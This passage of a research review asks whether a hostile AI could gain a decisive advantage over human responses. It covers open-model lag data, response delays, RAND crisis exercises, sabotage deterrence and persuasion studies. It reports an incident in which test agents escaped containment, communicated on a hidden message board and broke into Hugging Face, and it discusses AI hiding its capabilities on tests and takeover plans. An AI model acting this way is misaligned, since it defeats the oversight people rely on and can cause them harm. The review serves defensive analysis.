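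Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applies a similar idea to competition with AI. If an AI with hostile aims controls 1% of the world's resources and people control 99%, people can expect to keep about 99% of long-run influence, according to an argument by Jessica Taylor that Christiano cites. If people are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, there are 100 equal competitors, and by symmetry each should expect to end up with a hundredth of the total. The strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever plan the AI has for gaining lasting influence, a group of people with equal resources can carry out an equivalent plan.

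If that were always true, an AI with a small share of the world's resources could never have a decisive strategic advantage, however clever its plan, because people could use the same plan with far more resources. But Cortés began with a tiny share of the soldiers in Mexico and finished in control of the capital. The peoples he fought were not as good as he was at what he was doing, and an AI might be further ahead of people than he was of them.

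To match a hostile AI, people would need AIs that are as capable and are willing to work for them. Christiano considers failure to build such AIs the most salient way the assumption could fail. But even willing AIs might be at a disadvantage. A hostile AI can pursue its goal by any plan, while an AI that serves people has to respect their wishes as it gains influence they can later use for whatever they decide they want. People may reasonably reject a plan that is too complicated for them to understand, whereas a hostile AI can carry out such a plan without anyone's permission.

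Symmetry also fails if one side can gain by destroying things. An AI doesn't need clean air or food as people do, so if it can make the air unbreathable, people gain nothing by doing the same. They need a defence in place before the attack, and that may take far more resources than the attack itself.

People also spend most of their income on things other than influence. Suppose the AI reinvests everything and its resources grow by 10% a year, while people consume more of theirs and grow by 5%. The AI would go from 1% of the total to half of it in about a century. This would happen without any conflict, and people could have copied the AI's strategy at any time by consuming less. The assumption is only about what people could do, so it can be true even while they steadily fall behind.

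### How far behind the followers are

All these arguments depend on how close the defenders' AIs are to the attacker's. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead is enough and give several reasons why a large one is hard to keep. Each improvement at the frontier may take more resources than the last, so followers can catch up with less than the leader needs to advance. They can also train their own models on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. Followers may also steal the leader's model, since people generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, where level five means withstanding the best-resourced states. A state that feared domination might also sabotage the leader's data centres or even bomb them.

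Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are writing about competition between states, and not all of this helps against an AI that acts for itself. A government could match a hostile AI's capabilities by stealing its weights, but it would then have another copy of the hostile AI. They also consider the objection that AIs improving AIs could produce a huge lead very quickly, and reply that such rapid progress makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no state gets the advantage. That is a good reason for states not to race, but it doesn't address the worry that the AI itself will gain the advantage. Bostrom's account of takeoff also implies that the same delay leaves a follower further behind when progress is fast.

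The best public measurements concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two organisations publish estimates of how far these trail the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, collects its results under *Open-weight models*. The UK's AI Security Institute, AISI, has given figures in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

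| Estimate | Abilities compared | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

For its 2026 estimate, AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran it on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

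For most of 2025 AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months, so by its own tests the gap has narrowed. Epoch AI's larger figure for October 2026 doesn't necessarily mean the gap has widened again, since Epoch used different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3. The choice of test matters a lot. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models at finding known weaknesses but trailed both at developing ways to exploit them. The British institute and its American counterpart jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found it significantly less capable than the newest frontier models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

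These lags are mostly between three and six months, or a little longer. Kokotajlo hoped for three months and feared that six would be too many. But a leading company's closest rival is usually another company with closed models, and it may be only weeks behind. On the other hand, these estimates compare models by release date, and a company may have a much better model that it hasn't released. An AI that attempts a takeover could well be an unreleased model.

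The figures show even less about defence. Breaking into a network tests a model's ability to attack, and a model that is six months behind in attack might be two months or two years behind in defence. AISI says its results don't support conclusions about other capabilities, which would include detecting a new disease or recognising manipulation. A model's test score also doesn't guarantee that it is trustworthy enough to guard anything.

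It isn't clear whether defenders should want a short lag between closed and open models. AISI treats the lag as time for organisations with access to the best closed models to repair their systems before criminals get the same abilities without safeguards. For that purpose, a long lag is better. Buterin wants a short one because he thinks defence is unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead. He and Kokotajlo both think blanket opposition to open models has become riskier, though Buterin doesn't conclude that companies should push the frontier forward just because they publish their models. A government worried about both criminal misuse and one actor getting far ahead can't address both dangers by choosing one length for the lag.

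Price is a more straightforward advantage for the followers. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at one of its simulated networks costs about $85 with the older closed models, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open models. Defenders who can't match the leader's quality may be able to afford many more copies. Carlsmith left open whether numbers make up for quality.

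Having the tools early also doesn't protect users until the fixes are installed. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. It turned the fixes for six releases into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had found the flaws first, as Buterin hopes they will, but users were still exposed until the update arrived.

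At least one defender has used a weaker AI in a real emergency. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of open releases, calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

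## How governments, laboratories and publics react

Good defensive tools only help if defenders use them in time. Defenders facing an AI that is trying to take over have to notice that something is wrong, work out who or what is behind it (attribution), decide what to do, and act. Each step takes time, during which the AI may make some responses useless.

Let $d_1$ to $d_4$ be the delays at the four steps, and let $T_r$ be the time from the start of the attempt until response $r$ would come too late. If defenders take the steps one after another, the response is feasible only if

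$d_1 + d_2 + d_3 + d_4 \leq T_r$

Suppose an AI has escaped into one data centre and copies itself to others, doubling the number it occupies every three days. The government can raid at most 30 data centres at once, so it has just under 15 days to stop the AI. If the government takes five days to notice the escape, four to attribute it, three to decide on raids and two to carry them out, the raids happen on day 14, when the AI occupies about 25 data centres, and they succeed. If ministers argue for three more days, the AI occupies about 50 and the raids fail. Twice as many raiding teams would give the government only three more days.

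Defenders don't always need to complete all four steps in order. Officials can prepare a shutdown while analysts are still looking for the culprit, and a company can lock an intruder out of its computers without knowing who it is. But an AI could deliberately slow the steps, for instance by making its attack look like another country's work or by influencing the people who have to decide.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

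The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long the steps took in one real emergency. It was not a takeover attempt. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and the agents broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold answers to the test. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some unauthorised internet access |
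| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
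| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises a further alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |

Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that it had not determined which model powered them. It was able to remove the agents from its own systems without knowing this.

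Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, but for a week after the intrusion it didn't know they were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, agents were still gaining access to more of OpenAI's internal systems, which set off the alert. Neither company could easily have made the connection alone, and they worked it out by comparing what they had found. OpenAI's staff discovered Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its investigation.

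The earlier alerts are more worrying, because people at OpenAI had noticed the agents' behaviour weeks before the intrusion. On 27 June they correctly attributed it to a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After the more serious discovery on 5 July, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found and restarted testing two days later, and the agents found another way out. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. It accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

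The delay before the intrusion came mostly from the time the company took to decide, and from one part of it not knowing what another had seen. A defender can fail to respond even when someone in the organisation has already noticed the problem and identified its source.

On 20 July, within hours of making the connection, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 software repositories that the agents were using to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work that used the same family of models, but on 29 July they shut down another version they had missed. Switching off one family of models therefore took nine days, even though one company controlled the models and didn't need permission from a rival or a foreign government. If an AI could survive on any one of twenty companies' computers, a complete shutdown would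 probably take much longer.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that a laboratory will stop a model after a serious incident. OpenAI says the model was a research prototype that it never meant to release, so it probably gave up far less by stopping the model than it would have by withdrawing a popular product.

The account of the missed alerts also comes mainly from OpenAI, which hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its key findings. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis but limited it to 7–13 July. That period excludes the alerts before 7 July and the company's response after the intrusion.

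We can't infer from the dates how long defenders would take to respond to a takeover attempt. An AI planning one would have more reason to hide than agents looking for test answers, so defenders could take much longer to notice it. But they would also have far more reason to hurry once they understood the danger. Hugging Face and OpenAI are technology companies with their own AI and security staff, so most other organisations would probably be slower.

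### A crisis exercise for officials

No government has publicly had to respond to an AI takeover attempt, so researchers have used exercises to study what officials might do. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes Robot Insurgency, an exercise that the American research organisation RAND ran four times from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

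The story begins after a cyberattack has hit self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, officials learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories, and nobody knows their goals.

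Participants gave very different advice depending on whom they blamed for the attack. If China had done it, they would treat it as an act of war and try to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they would want a broad coalition that included China. If an AI had done it, they would need China's help at once to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading. It would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

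Participants also favoured more aggressive and disruptive action because they did not know whether more attacks were coming. Slow attribution can therefore cause a worse problem than delay, because if a government wrongly blamed China in the first week, China might refuse to help in the second, when only joint action would work.

To avoid this, participants looked for measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of vital infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These measures remain feasible for longer because defenders can start on them before identifying the attacker.

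All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or how to switch off only those. Private companies build and run most of the equipment, and much of it may come from abroad, so officials would need the companies' cooperation at very short notice. Participants in one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and internet connections needed to organise a shutdown. Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

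Two of the groups also discussed the public, worrying at first about panic and later about what people might do to protect themselves. Some participants thought the government might have to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines. Others replied that people could easily destroy equipment needed to end the crisis. They couldn't agree on what civilians should do, but they agreed that the government would need a plan for talking to the public. These were officials' and analysts' guesses about the public, which took no part in the exercise.

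The exercise did not test whether any response would work. Nobody played the AI, and the organisers had written both stages in advance, so the agents spread regardless of what participants advised in the first week. Participants were also given the attribution on a set schedule, whereas real investigators might need months. They had to assume that technology and its weaknesses were much the same as in 2025, although defenders may have better AI by the time such a crisis occurs. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants might be able to attribute the attack quickly or rely on better-protected infrastructure. Those runs could show whether earlier investment would change people's decisions, but a different kind of test would be needed to find out whether it would stop an AI.

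### Last-resort options

Suppose the first three steps have gone badly and a hostile AI has already spread around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, another RAND study, asks what the United States could still do. He compares three options that might have a worldwide effect and that one country might be able to carry out alone at short notice:

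- Exploding nuclear weapons at high altitude to create electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics on the ground.
- Shutting down the internet worldwide.
- Releasing specialised AI tools to fight the hostile AI.

Vermeer finds none of these options reliable. Buildings would shield equipment from the electromagnetic pulses of nuclear explosions, and nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do without setting them off. Covering even a tenth of the world's land with strong pulses would take roughly 150 explosions. The pulses could also wreck the power supplies and communications that people needed to survive and fight back, while better-protected machines kept the AI running. Unless other nuclear powers understood what was happening, they might take the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

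A global internet shutdown might slow the AI's spread or make it harder for its copies to coordinate. But the internet has many alternative routes, much of its equipment lies outside American control, and a capable AI might find ways to communicate that ordinary users couldn't. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from infected computers and coordinate this work without the internet.

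Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more promising, though they don't exist yet. One kind would spread through computers and use up the processing power that the hostile AI needs. Another would search for copies of the hostile AI and delete them. But a tool might need as much independence as its opponent to win, and people could then lose control of the tool as well. Defenders might have an advantage in computing power, however, because they could give their tools whole data centres, while the hostile AI would have only the machines it could break into.

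These options can also interfere with each other. If a government shuts down the internet first, its own AI tools may be unable to reach infected computers. Vermeer suggests using the tools first, then an internet shutdown to limit further spread, with electromagnetic pulses as a last resort. He is not sure that even this combination would be enough.

Vermeer's conclusion assumes that the AI threatens humanity's survival, is already worldwide or soon will be, and can run without human maintenance. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, and non-technical ones, such as deterring the AI or bargaining with it. Some of these might have worked a few weeks earlier, when there were fewer copies to find. He calls his analysis preliminary, and it rests on published research and his own reasoning rather than new experiments. It gives good reason to expect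 that a late response by one country would fail, but is much less informative about an early response by several.

### Why governments may hold back

Officials may delay even when they have workable options. RAND also ran three exercises in Europe, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. In the scenario, criminals use an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. Participants had to decide when a growing number of attacks becomes a national crisis rather than a routine problem for security staff, even though no single attack might be severe enough to settle the question.

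The government in the story had also funded and publicly supported the company that made FlowGPT, so acting against the company would mean admitting that it had failed to supervise it. Then a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safety restrictions. The government could pressure FlowGPT's maker, but it could not control a model that anyone could download. A response aimed at one company could become useless while officials were still deciding on it.

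Some evidence also suggests that experts expect little from lawmakers. In January and February 2025, RAND researchers asked 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures against AI catastrophes over three rounds. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* reports that the specialists had limited optimism about whether most of the measures were feasible or desirable, and became more sceptical as the study went on. The researchers concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

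The specialists gave these answers almost a year and a half before the Hugging Face intrusion, and frightening events can change what governments are willing to do. Their answers also concern laws meant to prevent a catastrophe, and a government that can't pass such a law in peacetime might still shut down a data centre in an emergency. But if an advantage only has to hold against likely responses, this kind of political reluctance can help create it.

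Waiting can be sensible when officials don't yet know what they are facing. *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage* (Chessen, 2026) compares seven broad strategies for the period before superintelligence, including a moratorium, deterrence and faster development. Chessen argues that each depends on unsettled assumptions, and that committing too early can close off options, as can committing too late. The officials who blamed China in the first week of the Robot Insurgency crisis would have committed too early.

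### Preparing before a crisis

Defenders can avoid some of these delays by preparing before an attack. A hospital with a backup system that works without the internet can switch to it without first identifying the attacker. A legislature can decide in advance who may order a data centre to shut down and under what conditions, so nobody has to debate it during an emergency.

Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise mostly wanted preparations of this kind. They asked for experts who could analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, secure communications, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. They also wanted plans for shutting down particular machines and a private channel to China for discussing a rogue AI. The channel would be especially valuable because China could use it to share what it knew about the attack, which could speed up attribution. It could also speed up joint action,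 because the two governments would not have to build enough trust to talk while their power stations were failing.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States prepare for whatever course AI takes by making its AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.) The strategy aims to avoid disaster and keep options open without requiring the United States to win a race or slow anyone else down.

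Strengthening infrastructure in advance has a practical advantage over plans that depend on recognising the dangerous moment, because a government can justify it as protection against ordinary crime and war. But preparations can go out of date, and they may protect against the wrong attack, as hardened systems would if the AI chose a slow build-up. A shutdown plan also needs regular practice, because staff leave, companies move their machines, and the person with the authority to give the order may have changed.

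### Sabotaging a rival's project

The most drastic preparation is to stop a dangerous AI before anyone finishes it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that expected a rival's superintelligence to threaten its survival would sabotage the project, perhaps first with cyberattacks and then with missile strikes on data centres and their power supplies. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other.

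One argument holds that the expectation of a decisive strategic advantage can prevent anyone from getting one, because states would give up an open bid for dominance if they knew their rivals would sabotage it. The argument also applies to an AI that acts on its own, since an American superintelligence would threaten China at least as much if it escaped American control.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and estimates how likely each is:

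1. China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If both of these are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives

$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$

This estimate is one researcher's judgement, and small changes in the probability of each claim change the result a lot. If each claim were 80% likely, the result would be about 51%. The estimate is also only for the threat of sabotage slowing AI development by six months or more, which is a much smaller effect than preventing superintelligence altogether.

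China would first have to notice what its rival was doing. Delaney thinks Chinese intelligence could probably follow technical work in American laboratories, whose security is unlikely to keep out a determined state. But knowing what a system can do today is easier than predicting how its successors will change the balance of power. Many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they might see every technical advance and still not realise the danger until late. A sudden breakthrough would leave even less time, though Delaney considers one unlikely because progress has been fairly steady.

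China would then have to decide when to act. Unlike a nuclear attack, which is a distinct event that a state can threaten to punish, AI becomes more dangerous gradually. The United States could add computing power and train larger models in steps so small that none seemed worth a war. An obvious limit would be the point at which AI begins to speed up its own development, but that change is also gradual.

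Delaney replies that a vague limit can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it probably takes fewer risks than if it knew that nobody would shoot. A saboteur could also show where its limits were by starting with small attacks and leaving time to negotiate. This works better when AI develops over years, because a fast takeoff might not allow enough time for small attacks and negotiations.

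Fear of escalation is a stronger reason for China to hesitate. No two nuclear powers have fought a major direct war, and missile strikes on American soil could start one. China might instead try to catch up by copying American methods or stealing models. This could work and make sabotage unnecessary if progress were slow, but fast progress could leave China too far behind to respond.

Even determined sabotage might fail if the United States moved AI development into hardened underground data centres or spread a model's training across many sites. Delaney notes that AI computing is currently concentrated and fairly easy to sabotage, and that hardening it would take time and money. But states that expected sabotage would have good reason to start hiding and protecting their projects. Any agreement to go slowly would therefore depend on inspections or other ways of checking that nobody was secretly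 racing ahead.

Some measures that would support deterrence would also increase other dangers. Delaney suggests that supporters of deterrence might want laboratories to stop short of the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could monitor their work and sabotage it without missiles. The weaker security would also help criminals steal a model, and perhaps help a model escape.

A bid for power by an AI that hid its own strength would be even harder to deter. When a state hides a project, the people working on it know what it can do, and a spy might recruit one of them or read their messages. But if an AI deliberately did badly on its developers' tests, even the developers would not know how capable it was, and a rival that stole all their documents could end up with the same mistaken estimate. A rival worried enough about AI progress in general might still stop such an AI through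 sabotage, but it would have to act without reliable evidence about that particular system.

States could also make the opposite mistake and go to war to prevent an advantage that nobody would have gained. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that a rival might attack because it believes AI will give the United States a decisive strategic advantage, even though that may never happen. They suggest the United States could reduce this risk by showing that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival.

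Such a promise is hard to believe, because an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage. Even a sincere government might change its mind, or lose office, once domination became easy. Public promises normally carry some weight because breaking them damages a country's reputation, but a country that no longer needed anyone's cooperation might not care. Patell and Guest think restraint could still help if rivals were unsure that such an advantage was possible, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would want to use the advantage against them. A little reassurance might then be enough to keep them from attacking.

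Restraint would do less to reassure a rival that mainly feared the Americans would lose control of their AI. An American promise not to use a superintelligence against China gives China little protection if the superintelligence doesn't obey the United States.

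## Whether an AI could be strong enough that no response matters

If an AI were so strong that even a quick, united response would fail, it would hardly matter whether governments were slow or divided. People who expect such an AI often compare it to a chess program. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to the publisher's description, they think superintelligences would beat humanity as easily as today's programs beat the best human chess players.

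If they are right, someone could predict the outcome of a takeover attempt from the AI's strength alone. In theory, the advantage would still depend on both the AI and the defenders, but in practice we could treat it as a property of the AI.

### Why every reply to a chess program loses

The Elo system gives each chess player a rating and turns the difference between two ratings into an expected score. If a program has the rating $R_P$ and its human opponent has $R_H$, the program's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

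$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_H - R_P)/400}}$

Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has a rating of about 3,550, and the best humans reach about 2,850. The formula gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.98 against a world champion and more than 0.9999 against a club player rated 1,500. (These figures are rough, because programs and people mostly earn their ratings in separate competitions.) The expected score depends on both players' ratings, but it varies so little among human opponents that we can predict the winner without knowing who the human is or how they play.

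Most experts think neither side can force a win from the starting position in chess, so there are presumably moves that would hold Stockfish to a draw, but people can't find enough of them. A perfect defence against a superintelligence might likewise exist, but it wouldn't be a feasible response if defenders had no way of knowing what it was.

The stronger player can win without being perfect. Stockfish can beat any human at chess, but *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that the engine misjudges, including one where it recommended a line of play that led only to a draw.

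### Better technology or larger numbers

To apply the comparison to the world, one has to explain how an AI would get so far ahead. MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate text from the book, gives an argument with roughly these steps:

1. A superintelligence would be at least as capable as a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed.
2. It could quickly turn this ability into much better technology.
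3. It would hide its abilities and aims until it could strike decisively.
4. It would then win for the same reason that a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

An AI that thought at 10,000 times human speed would do about 190 years of human thinking in a week. But new technology also needs experiments, which don't speed up just because the AI thinks faster. Suppose a weapon would take people ten years to develop, nine of them spent thinking and one waiting for test results. The AI could do the thinking in about eight hours, but the project would still take a year unless the AI could also shorten the tests.

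MIRI expects that an AI could be strong enough that no response would matter. People who design space probes already plan carefully and run simulations because real tests are slow and expensive, and a fast-thinking AI could treat every project this way. It might also prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow faster experiments.

Reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) agrees that such methods could save a lot of time. But he thinks inventing something like microscopic self-replicating factories might still be hard, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

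MIRI also claims that once AI can do something at all, it vastly outperforms every human at it almost immediately. In a LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter listed chess, essay writing and programming as counterexamples, and another agreed that the wording was "decidedly hyperbolic". The speed of this transition matters because an AI that spent years only slightly ahead of human scientists would give defenders time to study it and prepare.

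MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work. If it had ten independent plans, each with a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$

But the plans would probably not be independent. If defenders discovered one, they might shut down the AI and stop the other nine, so preparing more plans could even reduce the AI's chance of success.

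Holden Karnofsky makes a different argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which he published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022. It doesn't require superintelligence. He assumes an AI that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer, and that costs far more to train than to run. The computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for a year. For illustration, suppose training takes $10^{30}$ calculations and each copy needs $10^{14}$ a second. A year has about $3.2 \times 10^7$ seconds, so the number of copies would be

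$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14} \times 3.2 \times 10^{7}} \approx 3 \times 10^{8}$

Karnofsky compares such a population to 5–10% of all the working-age people in the world. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each computer, until there were billions. His remaining assumption, which he asks readers to accept for the sake of argument, is that the AIs coordinate with one another against people. Much of his argument depends on this, including his view that a balance of power between companies wouldn't help, since every company's AIs would be on the same side.

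People could still switch off the computers. Karnofsky accepts that they could attack the few places where most of the servers were, if everyone realised early enough what the AIs were doing. The AIs would therefore need somewhere safe to operate, perhaps on property rented by human allies or on a company's own servers, hidden by faked activity. If people found such a base, they might hesitate to attack it while the extent of the threat was unclear.

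This is a good argument that AIs could gain an advantage against the likely responses. It is a weaker argument that they would beat every feasible response, because people might win if they attacked the servers in time.

The three-chapter story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, in which an AI called Sable takes over the world, has a similar weakness. Kraus points out that Sable's developers do no real safety testing, that intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers, and that nobody suspects AI of starting a terrible plague. Sable therefore beats only one poor set of responses. By contrast, Hugging Face recognised in July 2026 that autonomous agents had attacked it. A story about an AI with an advantage against every response would need to show competent defenders losing.

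### How an AI could influence the response

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a competent response is unlikely because the AI would work to prevent one. It could choose when to act, hide its goals, and persuade or divide the people who might stop it.

Choosing the moment helps because defenders have to be ready all the time, while the AI needs them to be unready only once. Suppose that in any given month there is a 2% chance that a war, a disputed election or some other crisis leaves them unable to respond. If the months are independent, the chance of at least one such month in five years is

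$1 - 0.98^{60} \approx 0.70$

Waiting also has risks for the AI, since its developers might retrain it or someone might build a stronger rival.

Karnofsky compares patient AIs to a population that waits for a chance to rise up together against its government instead of making isolated, hopeless attacks. He expects some warning signs, but a population can start fighting very quickly once it sees that chance. While the AIs wait, their good behaviour encourages people to give them more work and more access.

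We can include this influence in the earlier calculation by letting the probability of each response depend on the AI's plan. The plan's overall chance of success becomes

$\sum_{r \in R_t} w_t(r \mid a)\, s(a,r)$

After the scare in the worked example, defenders had a 60% chance of hardening their vital systems, and a sudden attack had about a 43% chance of success. Suppose the AI persuades enough defenders that hardening is a waste of money. The chance of hardening falls to 15%, the chance of no organised response rises from 20% to 65%, and the chance of audits stays at 20%. A sudden attack now has about an 82% chance of success, even though the AI is no better at breaking into systems.

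Persuasion of this kind changes how likely a response is without making it impossible. But if a shutdown works only when twenty companies all take part, the AI may need to persuade just one to refuse, and the shutdown would then no longer be a feasible response for the other nineteen.

### How persuasive AI already is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published in June 2026) compared how well current AI models and human persuaders could change people's minds. In four experiments, they tried to persuade 6,923 people over 18,978 text conversations. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute.

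In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, then rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives the average shift compared with the control group.

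| Persuader | Shift in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place. They improved by only about one point, which could have been due to chance. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's.

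In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from 37 per conversation to about 12. Making more claims was associated with more persuasion, whether or not the claims were true, and people were bad at telling which were false.

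By September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and there was no detectable effect on a new donation.

A political crisis would differ from these experiments in ways that could help either side. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, had little at stake, and talked to a stranger with nobody arguing the other side. A minister deciding whether to shut down the country's data centres would have advisers, rivals and classified reports, and would probably be suspicious of advice from an AI. Shifting someone's view on a policy question by 13 points is also very different from persuading a general to ignore an attack.

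On the other hand, an AI that only wanted to delay a shutdown by two days would not need to change a minister's mind for ten months. It might also have had years of helpful conversations with the minister's staff in which to earn their trust. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations make the effects last or grow.

### What war does to cleverness

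In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2025), Weisiger doubts that intelligence can decide wars so completely. He argues that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant part of the time. In the worked example, where the AI had two plans, defenders who chose at random could limit its chance of success to 53%.

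However, a more intelligent AI might invent a third plan or get better at the other two. If every plan had a 95% chance of success against every response, randomising would achieve nothing. Weisiger's argument works when each side has some move that does well against the other, and MIRI argues that new technology would end that situation.

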